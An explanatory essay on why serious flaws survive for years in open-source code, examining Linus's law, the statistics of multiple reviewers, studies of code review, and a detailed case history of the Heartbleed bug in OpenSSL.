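# Long-lived bugs in open-source code and what they show about human inspection

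## Bugs, vulnerabilities and the ways code is checked

Open-source software has published source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Source code is the human-readable text from which a computer builds the running program. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, such as the core of the Linux operating system and the code that encrypts most web traffic. Serious flaws have remained in such code for years, and a few for decades, while experts read it, edited it and relied on it. These flaws were mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, and their history is an unusually good record of how well people can check a complicated object by reading it. That record is also relevant outside software, for instance to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations.

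### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its authors did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm, for example by reading someone else's password or taking control of a machine. Most bugs are only a nuisance. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

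In practice, it is often hard to tell an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. The Linux kernel project's *CVEs* explains that almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident even to the people fixing it. The kernel's developers therefore give a catalogue number to every bug fix they identify. What counts as a vulnerability can also change over time. Faster computers can make an old encryption method unsafe without any change to the code, and Shellshock, a famous vulnerability of 2014, began as a deliberate feature.

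An ordinary bug tends to come to light because users run into it and complain, as when a spreadsheet adds up a column wrongly. A vulnerability can stay hidden for years because it shows only on inputs that ordinary users never send. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that normal use does not include attempts to get in by improper routes, so errors that open such routes go unnoticed. They concluded that someone has to inspect the protective parts of a system line by line, and that those parts must be small and simple for the inspection to succeed.

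Testing often misses the same bugs that everyday use misses. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains that developers mostly test what should happen when the input is correct, while an attacker sends data in a form that normal use never produces. Testers also can't try every possible input. Wheeler calculates that a fast processor would need more than ten thousand billion billion years to try every input to a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers.

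### One flaw from beginning to end

In a hypothetical example, a programmer is working on a library (code that other programs use) that opens photo files. In March 2015 the programmer adds support for a new photo format and makes a mistake. The project records the change as a commit, a permanent record of who changed which lines and when, so anyone can later work out when a given line was added. Three months later, the maintainers package the current code as a numbered release, which is what most people install, and few of those people will ever look at a commit.

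| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | The introducing commit creates the flaw |
| June 2015 | A release carries it to users |
| September 2023 | An outside researcher finds it and reports it privately |
| November 2023 | The fixing commit removes it; the project publishes a new release and discloses the flaw under a CVE number |
| During 2024 | Users gradually install the new release |

A CVE number identifies one entry in the catalogue, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups assign the numbers under the CVE Program's rules. Each number includes the year when the flaw became public, or when somebody published the entry or reserved the number. Our imaginary flaw would carry a 2023 number although it dates from 2015.

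Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, divide such a history into four phases. The first runs from the flaw's introduction until someone discovers it. In the second, at least one person knows of the flaw but the public does not. The third runs from public disclosure to the publication of a fix, so there is no third phase when a project announces the flaw and the fix together, as happened here. The fourth lasts until every affected machine has the patch. The discovery date is the least certain of these dates, because an attacker could have found the photo flaw in 2019 and kept quiet.

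The lifetime of a vulnerability is the time from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it, here eight years and eight months. The delay between report and patch, here two months, measures how quickly the maintainers respond after a report. For the rest of its lifetime, this vulnerability went unreported. A project can fix every flaw within a day of its report and still have had each one in its code for a decade. Lifetime is therefore the better measure of how well readers find flaws, and average lifetimes are measured in years.

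A flaw can be removed and reintroduced before it is finally fixed, which complicates measuring its lifetime. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2017-18174, that entered the code in 2015. About a year later a developer removed it while tidying some error-handling code, and nobody labelled the change as a security fix. Six months after that, a commit adding new functions brought the flaw back, and within another month the developers fixed it for good. Alexopoulos and colleagues count the whole period as the flaw's lifetime because many systems run "stable" versions that take only critical patches, so a fix without a security label may never reach them. When one CVE number covers several mistakes, they measure from the earliest commit that introduced one to the last commit that fixed one.

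### Buffers and numbers that wrap around

Many of the best-known long-lived flaws are in programs written in C, a language from the early 1970s that leaves memory management to the programmer. A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one small number. When a program needs room for data, such as a name or a photo, it reserves a run of neighbouring boxes, called a buffer. If a program reserves 100 boxes and then tries to read the 101st, many languages would stop it. C has no built-in check, so the program carries on with whatever the next box contains.

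The harm from accessing memory outside a buffer depends on whether the program is reading or writing. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public dictionary of software weaknesses, defines an out-of-bounds read as reading past the end of the intended buffer, or before its beginning. Such a read can leak information, since the neighbouring memory may hold another user's data. Heartbleed, which exposed a large share of the web in 2014, was a flaw of this kind. Writing past the end is often worse, because it overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may include the record of which instruction the program should run next. An attacker who controls what goes into that record can make the machine run instructions of their choosing. The *Secure by Design Alert*, issued jointly by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, classes buffer overflows as "unforgivable defects" because effective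 ways of preventing them have long been available.

Numbers can go wrong as well. A program usually stores a whole number in a fixed amount of space. With 32 binary digits the largest value is 4,294,967,295, and adding one to it gives zero, much as an old car's mileage counter rolls over from 99,999 to 00,000. This is an integer overflow. MITRE's *CWE-190* gives a real example from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers. The code did the following:

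1. It read from the network a count of the responses about to arrive.
2. It checked that the count was greater than zero.
3. It reserved a buffer of four bytes (four boxes) for each response.
4. It went through the responses one at a time, writing an entry in the buffer for each.

If an attacker sends a count of 1,073,741,824, multiplying it by four gives 4,294,967,296. That is one more than the largest number 32 binary digits can hold, so the result wraps round to zero. The program then reserves a buffer with no room in it and starts writing more than a billion entries.

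MITRE's *CWE Glossary* calls this pattern, in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next, a chain. Here the integer overflow leads to the buffer overflow. A competent reader could easily miss it. The multiplication is correct in ordinary arithmetic, and also correct on the machine for every count below about a billion, which includes any count an honest user would send. The harm happens on a later line than the mistake. The code lacks an upper limit on the count, and a reader will notice that only after thinking of the limit. Some tools have the same difficulty. Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests have run, and Wheeler points out that this measurement can reveal untested lines but not missing ones.

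### Who looks, and when

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. The reviewer is usually the first person besides the author to see the change. Reviewers typically see the altered lines and a little of the surrounding code, and they have to judge at the same time whether the change works, whether it fits the design and whether others will be able to understand it. Inspection is a broader term for any systematic reading of code to find defects. A formal inspection follows a fixed procedure and gives each participant a role.

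After a project accepts code, maintainers read it in order to change it. Outside researchers read it to look for vulnerabilities, for money, reputation or curiosity, and they choose their own targets. An audit is a search through existing code for vulnerabilities, often by hired specialists. Audits are expensive, and close reading can cover only a small amount of code. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, the US standards institute NIST's advice to software producers, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) suggest manual review for small pieces of code that pose significant risk, typically under 100 lines, to answer a specific question such as whether the code checks its input.

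Code can also be checked automatically. Fuzzing tools, or fuzzers, run a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watch for failures. This tests inputs that ordinary users never send. Most of the problems fuzzers report are real, because the program actually failed when it ran. But a fuzzer has to reach the faulty code with a suitable input, and the failure has to be visible. Reading past the end of a buffer often doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer can trigger this bug without detecting it unless its operators have added extra memory checks.

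Static analysis examines code without running it. Black and colleagues liken it to the work of a human reviewer, since the tool works from the code as written. One analysis can cover many possible inputs, including ones no tester would think of. But most such tools rely on rules of thumb to finish in a reasonable time, and Wheeler warns that most are not guaranteed to find every vulnerability of even a single kind. AI systems built on large language models are more recent and can do several of these jobs. They can comment on a proposed change, search old code for flaws, or write an input to test for a suspected flaw and run the code on it.

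MITRE's entry on integer overflows lists both automated static analysis and manual analysis as highly effective at finding them, and fuzzing as moderately effective. But in the same entry, MITRE credits ordinary manual review of source code with only partial coverage. These are expert ratings, published without counts of flaws found and missed.

### What "scrutinised" can mean

People who call code well scrutinised may mean that anyone can read it, that somebody has read it while doing other work, such as adding a feature, or that somebody has searched it for flaws.

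The photo library shows how much these differ. Its code is on a public website from 2015, and thousands of people download it. In 2018 a maintainer changes the faulty function to support a new camera, but reads it only closely enough to see where the new lines should go. In 2020 a security firm audits the project, but spends its two weeks on the part that fetches photos over the network. The maintainers can now truthfully say that the code is public, that experts work on it and that professionals have audited the project, even though nobody has checked whether the faulty line is safe.

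The kernel flaw CVE-2017-18174 suggests that the second situation may be worth little. One developer deleted the flaw and another restored it, apparently without either seeing it as a security matter. Even a deliberate search is limited by what the reader is looking for. Black and colleagues note that any verification needs a reference to check against, such as a specification, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. Even a careful reader can miss a kind of flaw that is not on the list.

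A clean report from capable readers is evidence that code is secure, but not proof. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that security is a negative requirement, the absence of any way in, so proving it would require showing that someone had anticipated every possible threat. The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on how often the reader would have caught a flaw that was there. Suppose half of 100 files contain one serious flaw each, and readers raise no false alarms. A reader who catches nine flaws in ten will pass 55 files as clean, of which 5 (9%) are flawed. A reader who catches two in ten will pass 90, of which 40 (44%) are flawed. Both readers may be experts, and their reports on the files they pass look the same. A second reader helps only by catching flaws the first one missed.

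## Does having many readers make bugs easy to find?

If one expert can easily miss a flaw, the obvious remedy is to have more people read the code. Open source seems to provide those readers for free, since anyone can look. The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known statement of this idea in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), where he tried to explain how several thousand part-time volunteers had built Linux.

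### What Raymond claimed

Raymond claimed that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and in its early days sometimes released a new version more than once a day. The essay's chapter *Release Early, Release Often* also gives a longer version, which says that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

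The longer wording is a weaker claim than the slogan. Characterising a problem means working out what is going wrong, which can begin only after somebody has noticed the problem. Suppose a new release of Linux crashes whenever a certain printer runs out of paper. One user in ten thousand owns that printer and reports the crash, and one developer among several hundred knows printer code well enough to see the cause. This case fits Raymond's own explanation, that more users find more bugs because they stress the program in more ways. In a section he added in 2000, he described debuggers following different paths from the symptoms back to the mistake.

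A vulnerability, such as the overflow in OpenSSH, often has no symptoms that would lead someone to it. Torvalds had recognized part of this difficulty. Raymond reports in the same chapter that Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction but held that finding and understanding a problem both tend to happen quickly.

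Eric Raymond defended Linus's law, the claim that having many readers makes bugs easy to find, by pointing out that Linux machines ran for months or even years without stopping. If the law were false, he argued, a system that so many people had altered should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Long uptimes are reasonable evidence about bugs that crash machines, but poor evidence about vulnerabilities, which need not disturb normal use.

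Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006), a blog post from a company that was competing with Linux, points out that the longer wording of the law does not mention visual inspection. The wording also does not depend on open source. A company with a million people testing its closed-source program could claim the same benefit, and the post claims it for Windows.

### What the popular argument assumes

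The popular argument is stronger than Raymond's longer wording. It holds that open code is more secure because so many people can inspect it. Microsoft's post quotes a version from a paper that Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, had commissioned from a security firm. For the argument to work on a silent flaw, four things have to be true:

- People actually read the code.
- The readers are competent to recognise a vulnerability.
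- They are looking for this kind of flaw.
- Their misses are independent, so that one reader's failure to see a flaw does not make the next reader any more likely to fail.

Open-source code can go unread even though anyone may read it. In *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier complained that thousands of large companies used the faulty library for free and none took the time to review it after its release. A commentary that i360Gov republished describes the security of such a library as a public good, which gave these companies a reason not to review it. If one bank pays for an audit, every other bank benefits, so each can wait for another to pay.

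Fewer programmers can spot security bugs than their total number suggests. In a post collected under *April 2014* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued that secure programming is a separate and harder skill, and that most programmers, however brilliant, "have never been taught security". In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, a code change with a planted vulnerability. Sixty could not find it even after being warned it was there.

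Other participants in that experiment missed the flaw at first but found it once they were warned. They had the knowledge but had not been looking for a vulnerability. This seems common in ordinary code review, where security is only one of the reviewer's concerns. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of reviewers' comments were about potential security flaws.

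Independence is the least obvious of the four assumptions. Programmers learn from similar books and remember similar lists of common mistakes, so they tend to miss the same bugs. They also read the same misleading code, such as the correct-looking multiplication in the OpenSSH example. Readers can affect one another too, since someone who sees that four colleagues have already approved a change may well read it less carefully.

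### The arithmetic of many readers

The argument's appeal comes from a simple calculation. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that one reader finds a given flaw in one reading. That reader misses it with probability 1 − p. If n readers have the same chance and miss independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

If each reader independently has a probability p = 0.3 of finding a given flaw, one reader misses 70% of flaws, two readers both miss 49%, and ten readers all miss 2.8%. Thirty such readers would all miss about two flaws in 100,000, so on these assumptions a large group of mediocre reviewers is extremely reliable.

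But the calculation gives every flaw the same chance of being found. Suppose instead that a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 800 are ordinary, with p = 0.3, and 200 are hard, with p = 0.01. A flaw might be hard because it appears only when two distant parts of the program interact. Applying the formula to each group separately gives these numbers:

| Readers | Ordinary flaws left | Hard flaws left | Total left |
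|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 560 | 198 | 758 |
| 10 | 23 | 181 | 204 |
| 20 | fewer than 1 | 164 | 164 |
| 100 | 0 | 73 | 73 |

After ten readers, about 20% of the flaws survive, seven times as many as in the simple case, and nearly nine in ten of the survivors are hard ones. Putting the average detection probability, 0.242, into the formula underestimates the survival rate, predicting about 6%.

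Adding similar readers then helps very little. The first reader finds 242 flaws, but the eleventh finds about nine because the earlier readers have removed most of what such readers can see. After the first ten readers, ten more would remove about 40 flaws, while one specialist who finds 30% of the hard flaws and none of the ordinary ones would remove about 54.

The example also shows that misses can be linked even when readers never influence one another. The readers here miss any particular flaw independently, but someone reviewing the program doesn't know which flaws are hard. If nine people have missed a flaw, it is probably a hard one, and the tenth reader's chance of finding it is about 5%, compared with 24% for the first. A long record of clean readings may therefore be better evidence that any remaining flaws are hard to find than that none remain.

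These probabilities are invented, and real ones vary a great deal with the reader and the flaw. But the same pattern appears whenever some flaws are much harder than others for everyone in the group to see.

Raymond partly anticipated this. He wrote that each co-developer brings a slightly different perspective and a different set of tools, so a larger group raises the chance that "someone's toolkit will be matched to the problem". On this argument, a larger group helps because its readers differ. He also thought it an advantage that contributors select themselves, since people who take the trouble to understand a program and propose a fix probably have something useful to offer. But volunteers also choose what to read, so code that interests none of them may get no readers.

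### Raymond's reply after Heartbleed

When Heartbleed became public in April 2014, many people thought it refuted Linus's law. The flaw had been in OpenSSL, the free library that encrypted much of the web's traffic, for about two years. Raymond told the *New York Times*, in an article reposted by Innovation Toronto, that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs".

Taken literally, the reply that nobody looked at the Heartbleed code is wrong. According to Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*, OpenSSL's logs show that one of the project's core programmers vetted the code before its release. Datamation reports that Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, said both he and a reviewer missed the bug.

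A more charitable reading is that too few people read the code. Seggelmann drew the same conclusion and called for more reviewers. Arithmetic partly supports this view. A reviewer with a 0.3 probability of detecting each flaw misses seven in ten on average, so one person's miss is almost no evidence of what fifty readers would have found.

Datamation notes that Linus's law applies only if enough people look at the code. If "enough" means "as many as it takes to find the bug", then every surviving bug means there were too few readers, and no evidence could count against the law. To make it testable, someone would have to say in advance how many readers, and of what kind, are enough for a given piece of code.

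Accepting this reply also means giving up the popular argument. If even OpenSSL, which was open, important and used almost everywhere, did not attract readers, then people cannot infer from a program's openness and popularity that anyone has checked it. Heartbleed is weaker evidence against Raymond's longer wording, because users had no problem to report. Once someone had found the bug, diagnosis was fast. Schneier writes that Neel Mehta, the Google security team member who reported it, quickly realised how devastating it could be.

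### What studies of real projects found

Researchers have tried to test the idea by comparing heavily reviewed code with less reviewed code, but their results conflict. Datamation cites Robert Glass, a writer on software engineering, who holds that the number of reviewers does not correlate with the number of bugs reported. Braz and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which more reviews and more reviewers were associated with better security, and a study of Chromium that contradicts them.

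*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) is the largest comparison here. It covers 2,881 projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code, with 354,548 proposed changes and 464,280 issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests from users and developers. Thompson counted a change as unreviewed if its author accepted it into the project without anyone else commenting. He then checked whether projects with more unreviewed changes had more bugs, after adjusting for size, age, popularity, number of contributors and several other factors.

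Projects with ten more unreviewed changes had 3.0% more issues of all kinds and 1.7% more security bugs. The number of people commenting on a typical change made no detectable difference to either count. Projects whose reviewers wrote more comments on specific lines had fewer issues overall, but not detectably fewer security bugs.

Half a million issues were too many to read by hand, so Thompson labelled 1,097 himself, trained a neural network on 987 of them and kept the other 110 for testing. He then used the network to estimate the share of issues in each project that were security bugs, which came to 4.5% overall. In tests where security bugs made up at most a fifth of the issues, the estimates were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points, a large error relative to 4.5%. Thompson argues that such errors should be unrelated to how a project handles review. If so, they would make a real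 effect harder to detect but would not create a false one.

Meneely and colleagues studied Chromium in 2014 and got a different result. By Thompson's account, they labelled a file in one release as vulnerable if developers later had to fix a catalogued vulnerability in it. The vulnerable files had been through many more reviews than the others, with more reviewers and participants, but fewer of those participants had experience fixing vulnerabilities. Meneely and colleagues suggested that the diversity of reviewers may matter more than their number. Thompson sees a possible "bystander apathy" effect, in which each reviewer leaves the hard work to the others.

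The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things. In three quarters of Thompson's projects, a typical change had at most one commenter, so his study mainly compares having no reader with having one. Chromium requires review, so the study there compares having some readers with having more. In the worked example, the first reader finds 242 flaws and the eleventh finds nine. The arithmetic roughly predicts what the studies found, a benefit from the first reader and no measurable benefit from later ones. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) note in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* that many projects that require review still release large numbers of vulnerabilities.

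Neither result shows that extra reviewers make code more or less secure. Developers probably assign more reviewers to code they already consider dangerous. If six people review the code that handles incoming network data and one person reviews the settings menu, the network code may still have more vulnerabilities, even though it might have had twice as many with a single reviewer. Files that change often also get more reviews, and each change can introduce a mistake.

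Another problem is that these studies count only the flaws somebody found, and more readers can raise that count by finding more of the flaws that were already there. The same ambiguity affects figures for open source as a whole. *Open Source, Open Threats* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) found that reported vulnerabilities grew by 98% a year between 2017 and early 2025, while the number of software packages grew by 25% a year. The paper checked whether greater community engagement could explain the surge and found that the average lifetime of a vulnerability had nearly doubled, which it interpreted as a sign of declining security. That interpretation is uncertain, because the average lifetime also rises when people start searching old code and find old flaws.

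Following the same project over time avoids some of these difficulties, since a project is more like its earlier self than like other projects. Thompson also did this. He found 102 projects where the share of reviewed changes had jumped from under 25% to between 50% and 75%, and compared them with 1,576 that had stayed under 25%. For a project that had 50 security bugs reported in the earlier period, his model predicts 21 in the later period if it adopted review at this level, and 34 if it did not. For a project that started with ten, the model predicts more bugs with review than without it, 13 compared with nine.

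The two predictions cross at roughly 29 earlier bugs, and the average project in the group that adopted review started with 14. So review seems to have helped projects that already had many security bugs, while most others reported more bugs than before relative to the comparison group. Some of that increase may be bugs that reviewers noticed. Thompson also suspects that the comparison projects were becoming less active, which would make review look worse than it was. In another 42 projects, where reviewers went on to cover at least 75% of changes, he found no significant effect on security bugs, but the estimate was very uncertain because there were so few projects.

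## Heartbleed: widely used code that few people read

Both critics and defenders of Linus's law have used Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) to support their case. The public record of its commits, review and discovery makes it possible to examine who looked at the faulty lines at each stage and what they could have noticed.

### What a heartbeat message is for

OpenSSL implements TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and any website whose address starts with "https". The heartbeat is an optional extension of TLS and of DTLS, a related protocol for connections where data can go missing without either side noticing. One computer sends a short message, and the other must return the same content at once to show it is still there. According to the standard that defines the extension, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)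 Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), a computer using DTLS could otherwise check this only by renegotiating the connection, which takes more work.

TLS needed a heartbeat much less than DTLS did, because TLS runs on top of a protocol that already keeps track of the connection. OpenSSL still turned the feature on for both. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014), the main study of the flaw's impact, points out that operators could not turn it off in a settings file and had to recompile the library.

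A heartbeat request has four parts:

- a type, which takes 1 byte
- the length of the payload, which takes 2 bytes
- the payload, the content that the other side must return
- at least 16 bytes of random padding, which the receiver ignores

The sender has to declare the payload's length because the receiver can't otherwise tell where the payload stops and the padding starts. The receiver knows how many bytes arrived in total, so it can check the declared length. If that length is too large for the message, the standard requires the receiver to discard the message silently.

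### One request with numbers

Suppose a browser sends the payload "hello". The request is 1 + 2 + 5 + 16 = 24 bytes long and declares a payload of 5 bytes. The server reserves 24 bytes of memory for its reply, copies in the five letters, adds its own padding and sends the reply.

An attacker sends a payload of a single byte, so that only 20 bytes arrive, but declares a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. A server with the flaw does the following:

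1. It reads the declared length and does not compare it with the 20 bytes that arrived.
2. It reserves 1 + 2 + 65,535 + 16 = 65,554 bytes for the reply.
3. It copies 65,535 bytes into the reply, starting at the first byte of the payload. The first 17 are the attacker's own payload and padding. The other 65,518 are whatever comes next in the server's memory.
4. It sends the reply to the attacker.

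The space reserved for the reply is large enough for the copy, so the server overwrites nothing and normally keeps running without an error. The neighbouring memory might hold another user's password or the server's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. An attacker could repeat the request and collect more memory each time.

The fixing commit, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), inserted two comparisons ahead of the copy. The server now discards a request if 1 + 2 + 16 is greater than the number of bytes received, since such a message is too short even for an empty payload. It also discards a request if

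1 + 2 + declared length + 16 > bytes received.

The server replies to the legitimate request because 24 is not greater than 24, and it drops the attacker's request because 65,554 is greater than 20.

### From the commit to the disclosure

Robin Seggelmann wrote the heartbeat code while he was a doctoral researcher in Münster, and he was also the standard's first-named author. Stephen Henson, a core programmer on the project, reviewed the code and added it.

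| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2011 | A draft of the standard contains the rule about discarding false lengths |
| 31 December 2011 | Henson commits Seggelmann's code, without the check |
| 27 February 2012 | Henson commits a fix by Seggelmann for other bugs in the heartbeat code |
| 14 March 2012 | OpenSSL 1.0.1 carries the flaw to users |
| 21 March 2014 | Neel Mehta of Google finds it |
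| 1 April 2014 | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| 2 or 3 April 2014 | Codenomicon, a Finnish testing company, finds it separately |
| 5 April 2014 | Henson commits the fix |
| 7 April 2014 | OpenSSL releases version 1.0.1g and discloses the flaw |

The flaw lasted two years and three months. For most of that time nobody is known to have noticed it, and then two groups found it within two weeks of each other. Schneier called this an odd coincidence, but Mehta's account makes it a little less surprising. *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) reports an interview with an Australian security podcast in which Mehta described reading OpenSSL's TLS code line by line. He did so mainly because other people had just found serious bugs in two other TLS programs, one in February and one in March. He sensed that such discoveries were accelerating and wanted to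 know what state the rest of the code was in.

Codenomicon discovered the bug through automated testing. According to *Heartbleed*, a presentation by a Finnish security specialist (Sovanto, 2014), one of the company's engineers was trying out new checks in its testing tools on 3 April. Durumeric and colleagues date the discovery to 2 April.

### How many sites it exposed

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable when Heartbleed was announced. They had to estimate the share indirectly because nobody had counted the vulnerable sites before the announcement, and many of the largest patched within hours. Two days after disclosure, 60% of the HTTPS sites supported the heartbeat, and 91% of those ran web-server software known to be affected. The upper estimate of about 55% assumes that all of these had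 started out vulnerable. The lower estimate is based on support for two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. Before the disclosure, 32.6% of sites in a monthly survey supported one of these versions, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software, which gives about 24%. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

Netcraft, a web survey company, found the heartbeat enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted websites it surveyed. These sites used about half a million certificates, the files that link an encryption key to a site.

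Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the disclosure. This makes widespread earlier use unlikely, though the recordings could have missed a few targeted attacks. After the disclosure, they saw attempts from almost 700 sources, the first in less than a day. Criminals later used the flaw. Wheeler cites a breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, that began with Heartbleed and affected an estimated 4.5 million patients.

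The researchers' scanner also had a bug. It marked each machine as safe by default and changed the entry only if the test showed the machine was vulnerable, so it counted machines that didn't answer in time as safe. The team noticed the bug and estimated that it made between 6.5% and 10.5% of the results wrong.

### What the reviewer could have seen

The reviewer could have caught the mistake without knowing distant parts of OpenSSL, because the new function had both the declared length of the message and its true length but never compared them. It read the declared length from the network and, some lines later, used it to copy memory. The lines around Henson's fix show that the original code also passed the true length, the number of bytes received, to an optional monitoring routine immediately after reading the declared length.

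The rule that called for the comparison was also available, in a draft of the standard by Williams, Tüxen and Seggelmann (2011) dated four weeks before the commit. The commit record, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (Henson, 2011), names Seggelmann as the submitter and Henson, a core developer of the library, as the reviewer. So the person who wrote the code had also helped write the rule. Seggelmann called the error "quite trivial" in an interview with Grubb, *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*.

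The two men had a second chance to catch the bug in February 2012, when Seggelmann submitted *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (Henson, 2012). In a valid message, padding fills the space between the payload and the end, so the patch dealt with the same layout that the attack exploits. It did not add the missing check, and OpenSSL released the code two weeks later.

Wheeler proposes a low-effort way to catch such bugs: a checklist that requires reviewers to show where the program validates each piece of data from an untrusted source. A reviewer who had to write down the line that validates the payload length would have discovered that there was no such line. The general weakness and the need to validate input were already well known in 2011, so the checklist does not rely only on hindsight. The method works on changes as they arrive but is much harder to apply to a large body of old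 code.

### Who looked afterwards

After the first review, most of the evidence concerns people who could have read the function but didn't. Test versions of OpenSSL 1.0.1 were public for two months before the release. In *Heartbleed*, a case study of the code and its development, Harris (2018) notes that nobody found the flaw in that time and doubts that anybody tried.

In December 2013, three months before Mehta's discovery, engineers on Google's Chromium project edited their copy of OpenSSL. The review record (Chromium, 2013) shows that they added 25 lines to t1_lib.c, one of the two files that contained the flaw. A reviewer commented on code around line 670, and the faulty function was around line 2,590 in OpenSSL's own copy. The engineers and the reviewer were capable and had the file open, but their task gave them no reason to read as far as the faulty function.

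Harris also blames the US government's validation of a separate cryptographic module designed to work with OpenSSL. The module had passed exhaustive tests, and companies that used it could describe their software as compliant. The validation did not cover the heartbeat code, but Harris thinks it gave large companies false confidence and was one of the main reasons the flaw lasted. That is plausible, though Harris offers no example of a company that skipped a review because of the validation.

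We can't know how many people read the function and missed the flaw, because readers who find nothing leave no record. Mehta found it by reading the code line by line, looking for vulnerabilities, so that kind of reading could work. His success doesn't show how likely it was to work, because a reader who failed would never have been interviewed.

### Testing the other explanations

Wheeler says that only one person was working on OpenSSL full-time when Heartbleed came to light. This largely explains why nobody reread the code after its release. It explains less about the original mistake, because a well-qualified person did review that code, though a less busy reviewer might have done better. Drawing on an essay by Steve Marquess about OpenSSL's finances, Wheeler writes that most of the project's income came from contracts for particular pieces of work and that it had turned some money away,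 so a shortage of donations was not the only problem. No client seems to have paid for a second review of the heartbeat code.

Unclear names and the size of the library probably made the flaw harder to see. Harris counted nine uninformative names in a dozen lines of the heartbeat code. In the faulty function, `payload` holds the payload's length and `pl` holds its location in memory, so a reader who takes `payload` to mean the payload itself may not think to ask whether it is too big. The project's style guide recommended short names such as `tmp`. The library had also grown from 119,710 lines in 2000 to 272,532 in March 2012. But Mehta found the flaw by reading the same code with the same names, and no experiment has compared how reviewers do on this function with clear names and with obscure ones.

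OpenSSL had its own allocator, the part of a program that hands out memory and takes it back for reuse. Early analyses of Heartbleed claimed that this allocator divided large blocks of memory into small pieces, so that a checking tool would see only the large block and miss a program reading past the end of one piece. Wheeler repeated this claim at first. He and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, then studied the code and concluded that OpenSSL did not divide memory in this way, and the two academics who had published the claim corrected their paper.

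An experiment also counts against the allocator as an explanation. In July 2014, Christopher Celi of the US standards institute NIST ran an affected version of OpenSSL, released in February 2013, with Address Sanitizer, a tool that checks every access to memory. The program handled an ordinary heartbeat without trouble, but a malicious one made it stop at once with a report of a read of 65,535 bytes. Valgrind, another memory checker, also caught the malicious heartbeat. The allocator did interfere with some other protections. Several experts had read it and misunderstood what it did, which Wheeler takes as proof that it was too complicated.

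The tests never sent the heartbeat code a false length. The code worked properly for correct requests, which are what developers mostly test. Wheeler argues that a thorough set of negative tests, which send input that the program should reject, would have found Heartbleed immediately. A tester who went through the standard and broke each rule in turn would have sent a false length, because the standard has a rule about them.

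Durumeric and colleagues scanned for affected servers by sending a harmless three-byte heartbeat message with no payload, no padding and a declared length of zero. The standard requires a server to ignore such a message because it lacks the minimum padding. Affected versions of OpenSSL answered it, while corrected versions and several competing libraries did not, so one message was enough to tell them apart.

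Many organisations ran automated tools on OpenSSL, and Wheeler reviewed the main ones. The static analysers from Coverity, Klocwork and GrammaTech did not find the flaw in their normal configurations, largely because there were too many layers of code between the network and the copy. GrammaTech's tool could find it with a slower kind of analysis turned on for the right part of the program, but Wheeler notes that someone who already knows where the problem is doesn't need a tool. The one exception he found was CQual++, a free research tool. Someone at a government laboratory reported that it had detected Heartbleed where commercial tools failed, but was difficult to run and interpret.

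Heartbleed rarely caused a crash, so ordinary fuzzing missed it. SAFECode's *Interview with Mike Ahmadi*, a manager at Codenomicon, records that the company had tested TLS software for years without finding the flaw. It succeeded only after adding Safeguard, a feature that examines the server's replies. One check compares the size of the reply with the size of the request. In the worked example, a 20-byte request produced a reply of about 65,000 bytes, more than 3,000 times as large. A result like that triggers a further check for data that should have stayed in memory.

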